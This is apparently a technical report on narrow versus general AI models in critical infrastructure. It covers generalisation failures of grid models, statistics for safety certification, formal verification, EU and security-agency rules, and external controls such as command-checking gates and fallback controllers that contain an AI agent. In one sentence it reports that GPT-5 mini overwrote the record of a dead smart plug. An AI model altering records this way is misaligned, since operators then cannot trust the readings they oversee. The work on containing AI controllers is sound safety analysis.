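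Errors on the original grid kept falling as the fine-tuning data grew to 250,000 solved cases of the same kind, but errors on the altered grid stopped falling at 10,000. The best model's error on the altered grid was still more than ten times its error on the original. The reactor study's gains from more data might stop in the same way outside its simulated conditions.

Adding a line causes more trouble than removing one because of what the training data contains, which at most includes grids with a line missing. In the DC approximation, a table of numbers B describes how the grid's buses are connected. For any set of voltage angles x:

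xᵀBx = Σ bₑ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The sum has one term for each line e, which joins buses i and j, and the positive number bₑ measures the strength of that connection. No term can be negative, so removing a line never raises the total. Suppose the training grids are an intact grid with a total of 10 and three grids with a line missing, with totals of 7, 8 and 9. Any average of these totals is at most 10. If a new line raises the total to 12, no average of the training grids matches the new grid, and the model has to extrapolate. Jolotia and Pareek note that this argument is only a guide to the full equations.

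They also lengthened some of the lines. At the original length, the fine-tuned GENCO was 7.6 times as accurate as the DC approximation. At five times the length, the two were equally accurate, and at ten times, GENCO's error was more than twice that of the DC approximation. A model trained from scratch on this grid alone did about as well as GENCO, so GENCO's broad pretraining didn't noticeably reduce the loss of accuracy.

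LUMINA's failure is more worrying for an operator. Its inputs do not include the electrical properties of the lines, so it gave the same answer however long they became. The correct answer changed, and when the lines were six times their original length, LUMINA's error was 1.8 times that of the DC approximation. The researchers also checked how well LUMINA's answers balanced the power at each bus, which can be done without knowing the correct answer. The imbalance stayed at 136 megawatts as the lines grew longer, so this check did not reveal the change.

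Heavy load is the rare condition most like the cold-spell problem. As load increases, voltages on a grid fall slowly at first and then steeply, up to a limit beyond which no stable solution exists. GENCO's training data stopped at about 1.25 times normal load, where voltages still fall fairly slowly. Near the limit, its fine-tuned version predicted far too little voltage drop, and its errors grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

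The other two models show how much the range of loads in the training data matters. On a 2,000-bus grid whose limit was 1.31 times normal load, LUMINA had been trained on loads up to 1.01 times normal, and GridSFM on loads up to 1.20 times. At the limit, LUMINA's error was 16 times that of the DC approximation, while GridSFM was still more accurate than the approximation. However, GridSFM also returned answers for loads above the limit, where the problem has no solution.

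The models' results were erratic on grids they had not been trained on. LUMINA was 17 times worse than the DC approximation on a grid that resembled its training grids in all five properties the researchers compared, including size and the number of loops. GridSFM did well on grids slightly outside its range but failed on the one furthest outside it.

*MxGPS* (Papaioannou, Tsantilas and colleagues, 2026) found that the models that were most accurate on familiar grids lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The errors of models trained for one task rose by 190 to 1,400 per cent, while the error of a model trained on two related tasks rose by 39 per cent. The researchers argue that the second task kept the model from memorising the layout of its training grids. But the percentages make the two-task model look better than it was, because its error was substantially higher to begin with. For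 example, an error of 1 that rises by 790 per cent ends at 8.9, while an error of 10 that rises by 39 per cent ends at 13.9.

A developer can reduce brittleness by choosing better training cases. *PFΔ* (2025) reports that models trained only on an intact grid did poorly with one or two lines out, and that training on single outages improved accuracy in both cases. None of the models became as accurate as the conventional solver. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that training on a small set of the most damaging outages, rather than every outage, is enough to make a model robust to the loss of any one line. This works for line failures because engineers can list them in advance, which is harder to do for everything that might happen in record cold.

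### Controllers that act on the grid

Controlling a system is harder for a model than calculating, because each action changes the conditions the model faces next. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests built with several European grid operators. A controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, by switching connections or adjusting generators. Its score is the share of the month completed before the grid collapses. Some tests include planned maintenance, and some also disconnect random lines without notice.

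On a 14-bus grid with maintenance only, the best controller scored 0.99. On the 36-bus and 118-bus grids, no controller scored above 0.29. Grid size seems to have mattered more than surprise outages, since the best score on the 118-bus grid was 0.19 without them and 0.28 with them. That comparison isn't exact, because the version with outages also had batteries. The scores are averages from training, so they don't show how a finished controller handles an outage not encountered in training.

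The controllers improved considerably when a simple rule made them do nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of capacity. The learned part then had to act only when the grid was under strain. On the 14-bus grid, the rule raised the best learning method's score from 0.74 to 0.99.

Older work tested unseen outages more directly. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) describes controllers that learned by copying an expert's decisions, then faced unplanned outages that were not in the expert's records. The paper suggests that these outages worsened an existing weakness of imitation. One small mistake puts the grid in a state the expert would have avoided, so the records don't show what to do next, and further mistakes follow. A possible remedy is to let the controller make mistakes in simulation and record what the expert would do from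 there.

Giving a controller better information about the network can also help. In *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026), a controller that received an extra description of the grid's shape did better than an otherwise similar one on outage scenarios excluded from training. Both controllers were specialised, so the improvement did not come from using a more general model.

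### Rare cases after compression

Compressing a model can remove an ability it rarely needs without much effect on its overall score. Suppose a bearing model classifies 99.0 per cent of readings correctly, and one reading in a thousand shows a particular kind of crack. If pruning destroys the model's ability to recognise that crack, its score falls only to 98.9 per cent. Xu and colleagues' comparison of pruned language models gives average accuracy over eight general tests, which would not reveal such a loss.

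Whether distillation preserves the ability to handle rare cases depends on what the student learns from. A teacher's probabilities can carry information about cases missing from the examples, as with the 3s in Hinton and colleagues' 2015 experiment. A student that learns only from final answers gets less of this information. In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 experiment on controller design, only the student that also learned from its teacher's reasoning could handle complicated machines. A compressed model that does well on easy cases therefore needs a separate test on hard ones, although complicated machines are not the same as rare faults.

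Developers can also choose teacher models by their strengths. *When to Trust, How to Distill* (2026) describes a small forecasting model that learns from several broadly trained ones, with a component that selects which teacher to follow. Its test data includes weather records with abrupt changes during extreme events, a kind of case that averages tend to hide.

A utility can keep a file of rare events, such as past faults, near misses and simulated failures, and compare the original and compressed models on that file alone. With only a dozen events the comparison will be rough, but it can still show whether the compressed model has completely lost an ability.

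### When breadth helps

Broad training helped Chronos-2 forecast demand without weather information in all three regions, though that test did not single out unfamiliar conditions. It also helped GridSFM under heavy load, because its training had covered a wider range of loads. It helped GENCO little with longer lines, which its varied training grids did not include. Reliability depends on whether the training covered the particular change, and a narrow model can have that coverage too if its developer simulates the right cases. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* points out that developers still commonly build and check grid models for one system and one range of operating conditions.

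Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a well-understood job whose rare conditions engineers can list and simulate, such as the loss of any one line. It is weak for a small utility with a short data record, which would usually do better by fine-tuning a broader forecasting model.

These comparisons all involve models that take in numbers, so they don't show how a general language model would do. A language model might have an advantage in an unprecedented event because it can use written warnings. In the cold-spell example, an engineer might warn in a bulletin that heat pumps switch to heating elements below −10 °C, which the forecaster could learn only from demand data that doesn't exist yet. The language model could not be trusted with the arithmetic, but it could leave that to other software. In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang,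 Kapoor and Louise, 2026), a language model chooses which grid study to run, and established solvers compute every number.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A forecasting model that is unreliable at −20 °C is much less dangerous if it warns staff when the temperature is that low. The simplest way is to store the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and alert staff when a new value falls outside that range. In the cold-spell example, this check would have alerted them as soon as the weather forecast arrived.

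Checking each input separately misses unusual combinations. A standard statistical distance catches many of them. For two inputs it is:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are how far each input is from its average, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose a pump's bearing temperature and motor current usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the temperature is 1.5 above average and the current 1.5 below, D is 6.7, although each reading alone is normal. A hot bearing on a lightly loaded motor may well be failing, so the software should send both readings to an engineer instead of discarding them.

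Distance from the training data is a useful warning sign, but it does not predict every failure. LUMINA failed on a grid that was within its training range on all five properties. A check can also cover only the quantities that somebody measures, and LUMINA's inputs did not change when the lines grew longer. An operator has to catch such cases by requiring a new test whenever staff alter the equipment.

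False readings can also look normal, like those from the loose sensors that the federal regulator blamed at Taum Sauk. The control system there used no AI, but a learned model would have received the same plausible numbers. An independent estimate of the water level, such as one based on the volume already pumped, might have exposed the error.

Another approach is to train several models separately and treat disagreement between their outputs as a warning. Lee and colleagues suggest this for their reactor model, which currently gives doubtful and reliable commands in the same form. However, models trained on the same mild winters may all learn the same wrong slope, in which case their predictions at −20 °C would agree and raise no warning.

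Rapid switching in a model's output can also be a warning. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Arizona. According to the National Academies, which cite the official accident investigation, the car's software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and this delayed the braking. A supervisor program in a plant could monitor a model for the same rapid switching and respond to it.

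For some calculations, an exact method can check a learned model's answer. A grid operator can give the model's result to a conventional solver as a starting point. The solver then either reaches a valid solution or reports that it failed, as Jolotia and Pareek explain. This check gives up some of the speed that made the learned model attractive, so an operator might use it only for the most important cases. No such solver exists for predictions such as tomorrow's demand or the remaining life of a bearing.

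The warning threshold has to be loose enough that the forecaster doesn't raise an alarm on every frosty morning, which would lead staff to ignore it, but strict enough that the alarm comes before a shortage begins. The utility also has to decide in advance what to do after a warning. At the hilltop tank, a simple, well-tested fallback controller can take over, such as the rule that starts the pump at two metres. The load forecaster has no equally simple substitute, so on an unprecedented night the utility should probably buy extra reserve power and have an engineer make the forecast.

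## Testing, certification and official rules

Before a utility lets a model move the valve above the town, an engineer has to show how rarely the model will fail, and a regulator may have to agree. Premise 5 is that this is easier with a narrow model. That is clearly true of a model that takes in a few numbers, but much less true of a small language model, which can be nearly as hard to test as a large one.

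### How engineers set a target

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, starts from the harm and works back to a target. Suppose the valve would flood the town once in ten years without protection, and the authorities will accept one flood in 20,000 years. The utility adds an independent safety function that closes the valve in an emergency. Each emergency is called a demand, and the function may fail on at most this share of demands:

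(1 ÷ 20,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 0.0005, or one in 2,000

The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing on a demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
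| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The emergency function for the valve therefore has to reach SIL 3.

Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a relay or a motor from records of how often such parts wear out. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in it will cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. The standard therefore also prescribes how to specify, write, review and test software at each level. A neural network fits this scheme badly, because nobody writes a specification for its individual weights. The 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

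### What failure-free tests can support

If a model fails on a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 2,000 clean runs, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.15 per cent. The small language model that adjusted a simulated reactor's power finished all 2,000 test runs within 10 per cent of the target. If only larger misses count as failures, and each run counts as one demand, this result falls in the SIL 2 band. SIL 3 would take more than 3,000 clean runs and SIL 4 more than 30,000. With a stricter limit of 5 per cent, the model failed 53 times, which would support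 no more than SIL 1.

A single failure also raises the upper bound on the failure rate substantially, from 3/n to about 4.7/n for n runs. One failure in 2,000 runs therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.24 per cent.

A model that steers a reactor works continuously, however, so the hourly scale applies. Even at 100 seconds each, 2,000 runs total 56 hours. Without a failure, that supports a claim of less than about one failure per 19 hours. SIL 1 would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years, and SIL 3 would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years.

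Simulation makes these figures more achievable, especially for a small model, which needs less compute to run. If a simulator works 100 times faster than real time, 10,000 copies could cover 30 million hours in a little over a day. But a simulator can be wrong about the plant, and simulated testing cannot support a failure rate of one in ten million hours if there is a one per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something important.

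The formula also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the conditions the model will meet. Two thousand hours drawn at random from four mild winters support a claim about performance in mild winters, but not at −20 °C, where the load forecaster in the earlier example failed. The problem is worse for an emergency function, which is needed only in abnormal conditions. A year of uneventful service may contain no such conditions and so never test the function. Engineers have to list the possible emergencies, simulate them and test the model on each kind separately, and they may still leave one out.

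Retraining or compressing a model produces a different model, so strictly speaking, the count of test runs without a failure starts again at zero. A utility can rerun the tests overnight on a small model it keeps on its own computers, but it may not find out when a developer changes a general model that it uses through an online service.

### Covering the range of inputs

A model that takes a narrow range of inputs is easier to test fully. Suppose the bearing model takes in vibration, temperature and current, and an engineer divides each into 20 bands. That makes 8,000 combinations, and she can test every one. With ten inputs there would be about 10 trillion. A technician's note of 50 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10²⁰⁰ forms. Most of these are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

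The reactor-control model is a language model, but it needs only two numbers, the starting power and the target. If the software around it accepted only tenths of a per cent, there would be about a million possible pairs, and its developers could run every pair through the simulator. With the model's randomness switched off, these tests would establish how it behaves on a healthy simulated reactor, but not how it behaves with a stuck control rod. This advantage does not come from the model's weights, since a general model that received the same two numbers would have the same million possible inputs.

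Models that take in only numbers can also have too many inputs to test fully. A forecasting model that reads a week of hourly demand has 168 inputs, and a second of vibration data may contain thousands of readings. Engineers can test only scattered combinations of input values and must assume that the model behaves similarly in between.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can replace that assumption with a proof that covers every input in a chosen range. In a very small network, the proof can be done by hand. Suppose a bearing model has two inputs, temperature t and motor current c, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes:

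h₁ = max(0, 2t − c)

h₂ = max(0, c − t)

output = 0.5h₁ − h₂

The software raises an alarm if the output exceeds 0.6. The owner wants an alarm whenever the bearing is hot and the motor is lightly loaded, say with t at least 0.8 and c at most 0.2. In that range, h₁ is between 1.4 and 2, and h₂ is always 0. The output is therefore between 0.7 and 1, so the alarm will sound for every such reading, including untested ones.

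In a larger network, the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer until they are too loose to prove anything. A verification program then splits the problem into cases, according to whether each max(0, …) unit outputs zero. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, though a good program rules out most of them in large groups. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also proved several safety properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs, 300 units and about 13,000 weights.

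Verification tools have since handled networks with millions of weights. One of the largest problems in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, involves an image classifier with about 138 million. But the tools only have to determine whether small changes to one particular picture can alter the classifier's answer, which is much easier than proving something about every picture. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to what can be proved as of 2026. A proof over a wide range of operating conditions is realistic for a small network with a few inputs, while proofs for much larger networks usually cover only inputs very close to individual examples.

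The proofs have other limits. An engineer has to state the desired property mathematically, which is easy for "raise an alarm in this range" and very hard for "give sound advice". Many proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors on a real computer can make a verified network violate the proved property. A proof about a network also can't establish that the physical equipment is in order, for example that the level sensor is still attached to the reservoir wall.

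A narrow language model may lie far beyond these methods. The reactor-control model is tiny for a language model, but its 360 million weights are nearly 28,000 times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks has. Its layers also multiply together numbers that each depend on the input, so the calculated ranges widen faster. It writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the next input. Published proofs about models of this design mostly concern small classifiers and changes to one or two words. An operator would do better to verify the conventional software that checks the model's commands, especially now that AI can write proofs about such software.

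### Whether small models are easier to understand

An engineer can follow the reasoning of a model that is a three-term formula or a short list of rules, and may find faults that testing missed. Researchers have also worked out in full how a few very small neural networks operate. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer network that had learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, and found that it used trigonometry. That task has an exact answer and a structure that mathematicians know well, whereas the warning signs of a worn bearing are less regular.

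Pruning a larger model does not necessarily make it easier to understand. In the language model that Michaud and colleagues pruned, the skill at Python seemed to be spread over many units that also served other purposes, and a pruned model would still rely on such units.

CISA and ASD's ACSC say language models, predictive models and deep-learning systems are all often opaque, and they treat it as an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT. They advise owners to look for interpretable models where possible. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that project participants found explainability alone insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences. Narrow models are therefore easier to understand only if they are also simple, and even then this does not replace testing.

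### What nine security agencies recommend

The joint guidance of December 2025 is the broadest official advice on AI in control systems, but it is not law. Its firmest statement is that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because a language model may invent a plausible reading or explanation and an operator may act on it.

This warning applies to a type of model, regardless of its breadth. It covers a small language model trained only on reactor procedures, but not Chronos-2, a forecaster pretrained on data from many fields, because Chronos-2 only continues series of numbers.

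The agencies' other recommendations apply to any AI. Where a model changes control logic, they want a person to have to step in when a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the equipment's state triggers a review. At the hilltop tank, the model might be allowed to change the level at which the pump starts by up to ten centimetres but need an operator's approval for anything more.

The agencies also want thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. This works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI lose that skill.

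Owners should press vendors to disclose where a product contains AI, where the model runs and who supplied its parts. A vendor that discovers its AI can give improper advice should tell its customers, and the operator should be able to switch AI features off. For a cut-down model, the contract could also require the vendor to name the original model and repeat its tests after compression.

The agencies also ask owners to compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a fault is developing in one pump-week in 1,000. The bearing model catches 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of healthy weeks. In 10,000 pump-weeks it will catch nine faults and raise about 100 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 will be real. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, even though the model classifies about 99 per cent of pump-weeks correctly.

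CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires, and that existing international AI standards are mostly written for office computing.

### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028.

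Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030. Owners who retrain a model every year will want to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count AI as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting dangerous conditions, preventing a start or triggering a safe stop. The system must also belong to an operator that a member state has formally designated as critical. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples.

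| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It performs a safety function |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Anomaly detection that a grid operator then checks | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
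| Forecast of grid imbalance, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to harm, although an error could affect grid stability |
| Maintenance prediction for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems keep working independently |

The second and third rows are hard to tell apart, and a supplier could reasonably place the same product in either. The duties probably would not apply to the bearing model, since the controller still stops an overheating motor by itself. They probably would not apply to the load forecaster that failed in the cold spell either. The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so an owner who installs an independent fallback controller may take the AI out of the high-risk class.

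The draft guidelines date from May, before the law changed in July. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely to improve performance or efficiency, without any safety aspect, is not a safety component. However, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if it would otherwise fall under that exclusion. Suppose the valve belongs to a drinking-water reservoir whose owner uses a model to release water at the cheapest times. The draft guidelines might exclude the model because its purpose is to save money. But a failure would flood the town, which should make the model a safety component under the amended law. The Commission will have to reconcile the two in its final guidelines.

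### Safety standards, reactors and the grid

Standards bodies are still working out how functional safety standards should cover AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC is preparing a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Voting on the draft of its third part, which gives worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

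BSI, the British standards body, says the new specification is needed because the general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. The specification will apply to all types of AI unless otherwise stated. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for the first part, lists three uses: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Engineers will have to apply the specification together with existing standards such as IEC 61508, so the SIL targets will remain.

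Nuclear regulators have so far relied on their existing rules. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas needed clarification. But an NRC working group observed that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a rehearsal in which one national laboratory prepared a mock application for an AI safety system and another worked out how to evaluate it.

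The NRC (2026) has explored basing the level of scrutiny for AI that monitors equipment condition on four factors: how much the component matters to safety; whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts; what a failure would cause; and how well proven the technology is. The breadth of the model is not one of these factors, though a narrow model of a familiar kind might be better proven.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators also published a joint paper on AI (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), which they describe as neither requirements nor guidance. MeriTalk reports that it favours continuous monitoring and a modular approach. The modular approach slightly supports using narrow models, because modules with separate jobs are easier to test one at a time.

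The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards for the US power grid. According to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, NERC told the Department of Energy that AI can support the grid's operation, planning and security, and said it would monitor the risks. Schlottmann, who works for a contractor that helps utilities comply, adds that AI does not change utilities' basic obligations. A utility is still responsible if it breaches a standard because its model made a mistake.

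### Whether any rule prefers narrow models

None of these rules or recommendations favours a model because it is narrow. The US executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 comes closest in its wording. It directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for scientific research that provides, among other things, "domain-specific foundation models", and nuclear energy is one of its priority fields. But the order aims at faster discovery, lists AI agents alongside the specialised models, and places no duties on utilities. It is a reason to expect more grid and reactor models from the national laboratories, but it contains no finding that such models are safer.

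The duties EU law imposes depend on what a system is for and what would happen if it failed. They may be easier to meet for a narrow model, because its intended purpose is obvious and its provider can describe the training data. The bearing model was trained on a few years of readings, whereas a general model is trained on a large share of the internet, which its developer may be unable or unwilling to account for. A utility that gives a general office assistant a safety task can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

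The amended law can make that second course harder. It normally requires the original developer to help the new provider with documentation and access for testing, but not if the developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility that ignored such a notice would have to assemble the evidence without the developer's help.

The law does treat general models differently in one provision about suppliers. A company that builds a high-risk system from other people's components must agree in writing with each supplier on the information and technical access the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Building on a free general model therefore takes more paperwork than building on a free narrow one, but also gives the builder a firmer claim to the information needed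 for testing.

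## Limiting a general model instead of narrowing it

Instead of narrowing a general model, an owner can restrict what its outputs can do. Premise 6 is that this would not work as well as narrowing. That is true if the restriction is only an instruction, because the model may not follow it. Restrictions outside the model are stronger. Conventional software can check each action the model proposes, or a simple controller can take over when the plant approaches a limit. The owner can also keep the model in the design office, with no connection to the plant.

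### Checking each proposed action

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in which language models leave the grid calculations to other software. An engineer types a request, such as raising the load at bus 10 to 50 megawatts. The language model selects the appropriate study and runs an established power-system solver. Other software then checks that the solver reached a solution and that power in and power out balance almost exactly. If a check fails, the system tries different settings or another algorithm, or asks the engineer to clarify. The model explains the result using numbers from the solver's stored output.

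All six language models that the researchers tested could find the cheapest generator settings for a 118-bus test grid. When asked for the five most critical lines, five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 per cent, but GPT-5 mini gave a slightly different list, with a worst overload of 165 per cent. The solver can guarantee its own calculations, but not the model's choice of which cases to report.

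One of the sample runs also shows a gap in the checks. The grid's load was 4,242 megawatts and its generators produced only 3,868, yet the software rated the solution 7.2 out of 10 and let it through. The language model's answer included the shortfall and a possible explanation, that the two totals might have been reported on different bases. A check meant to protect a plant would have to block a solution with such a mismatch.

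GridMind analyses grids but does not operate them. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, adds the step needed for control, a rule that decides whether a command reaches the equipment:

G(x, a) = 1 if command a is well formed and f(x, a) is in the safe set S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

Here x is the current state of the grid, and f(x, a) is the state that a conventional grid model predicts after the command. The software sends the command only if G is 1.

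Suppose an agent proposes opening the line between buses 54 and 59 on the 118-bus grid so that a crew can work on it. The software first confirms that the line exists and that the agent may request this kind of command, then calculates the grid's state without the line. Jin and colleagues report that this outage would load two other lines to 118 and 121 per cent of their ratings and lower the voltage at one bus to 0.928 of its normal value. If the limits are a maximum load of 100 per cent and a minimum voltage of 0.94, the command would cause three violations, so the software blocks it and sends a list of them to an operator. The agent might then propose changing some generators' output before opening the line. If the new calculation puts the two lines at 96 and 99 per cent and the voltage at 0.951, the software releases the commands.

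Rafy tested a simpler version, which checks line flows, generator limits and disconnections but not voltages, on a 14-bus grid. A random source stood in for the language model and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials. Rafy's check blocked all 421, while software that checked only whether commands were well formed released them all. Rafy points out that this result only confirms that the program follows its own rule, because the same grid model also determined which actions counted as unsafe. The check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds.

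In the more informative test, the software had wrong information about the grid. When the true line ratings were 20 per cent below those on record, it released 30 per cent of the unsafe actions. For example, a flow of 90 megawatts looks acceptable on a line rated at 100, but it is a 12.5 per cent overload if the line can carry only 80. With errors of up to 20 per cent in the load measurements, the software released 5.6 per cent of the unsafe actions.

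A check can block a bad action without supplying a good one. In a case study by Rojas and colleagues, a language model working with a solver fully repaired 17 of 39 grids in trouble after an outage and cut the total number of limit violations by about half. A person or another system would have had to finish repairing the other 22.

### A fallback controller that takes over

Some accidents develop through a series of commands that each look reasonable, such as letting a pump run a little longer every hour. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), deals with these by monitoring the plant as well as the commands. A complex main controller, which could be a large AI model, normally runs the plant. A simple fallback controller can run it safely, though perhaps less efficiently, and a switch hands control to the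 fallback when the plant gets too close to a limit. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

Engineers have to prove that the fallback can keep the plant safe starting from any state in what they call the recoverable region. They also have to prove that the switch always acts before the plant leaves that region, whatever the main controller does between readings.

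For the hilltop tank, the proof is short. Suppose the tank overflows at 4.5 metres and the pumps can raise the level by at most 2 centimetres a minute. The switch reads the level once a minute, the pumps take three minutes to stop, and the sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres. The switch must then act by the time the reading reaches:

4.50 − 0.02 × (1 + 3) − 0.05 = 4.37 metres

The lower limit takes more care. Suppose firefighters need at least 1 metre of water, the pumps take five minutes to start, and peak demand lowers the level by 1 centimetre a minute while they are off. If the running pumps can keep up with demand, the switch must act at:

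1.00 + 0.01 × (1 + 5) + 0.05 = 1.11 metres

If the pumps can't keep up and the level continues to fall by half a centimetre a minute through a two-hour peak, the switch must act 60 centimetres higher, at 1.71 metres.

The proof allows for the worst command the main model could send at any moment, so none of these numbers describes that model. The proof is equally valid for a network with a thousand weights and one with a trillion. It also holds when a utility retrains its model or a vendor changes it overnight, whereas either change would restart the count of failure-free tests on the model itself.

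The proof assumes that the model can affect the plant only through the pump command. It would no longer hold if an agent could edit the 4.37-metre setting or overwrite the level reading, as GPT-5 mini overwrote the record of a dead smart plug.

The quality of the main model still matters, because the fallback can also fail. The valve's emergency function needed SIL 3 when emergencies arose once in ten years. If a poor model caused one every month instead, the standard's hourly scale would apply. The target of one flood in 20,000 years is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ an hour on that scale, which requires SIL 4. A model that often triggers the fallback therefore makes the fallback harder to certify.

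Some jobs also lack a simple fallback. The tank has one, the fixed rule that starts and stops the pumps, which provides the return to conventional automation that the security agencies recommend. Closing the valve above the town prevents a sudden release, but the reservoir could then rise over the dam in a long storm, so a safe fallback would have to open the valve by the right amount for the water level and the inflow. There may be no simple procedure that can restore a grid after a blackout from every starting point.

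### Using the general model only at design time

A general model can also write or check a conventional controller in the design office, so that only the finished code runs at the plant. Messages sent to the plant then cannot mislead the model, and the pumps keep working if the model's supplier has an outage. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 designed a working controller for about 95 per cent of the simulated machines. The owner still needs evidence that the code is correct, and AI has recently made one kind of evidence much easier to produce.

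Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find any that crash it. The team turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. Users therefore have to trust the checker and the statement, but not Claude's reasoning.

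EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries and took a few weeks. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

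The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, and it relies on a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. The libraries may still contain other bugs. Another team has since extended this kind of proof to x86 processors, which most office computers and servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86.

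The Anthropic project provides little evidence about control software. A pump controller that ran the pumps whenever the tank was full could still satisfy the no-crash property. Control software also has to run for years without exiting, respond within strict time limits and often handle several tasks at once, and the proofs cover none of these requirements. To prove that the tank never overflows, an engineer would also need a mathematical model of the tank, the pumps and the town's demand.

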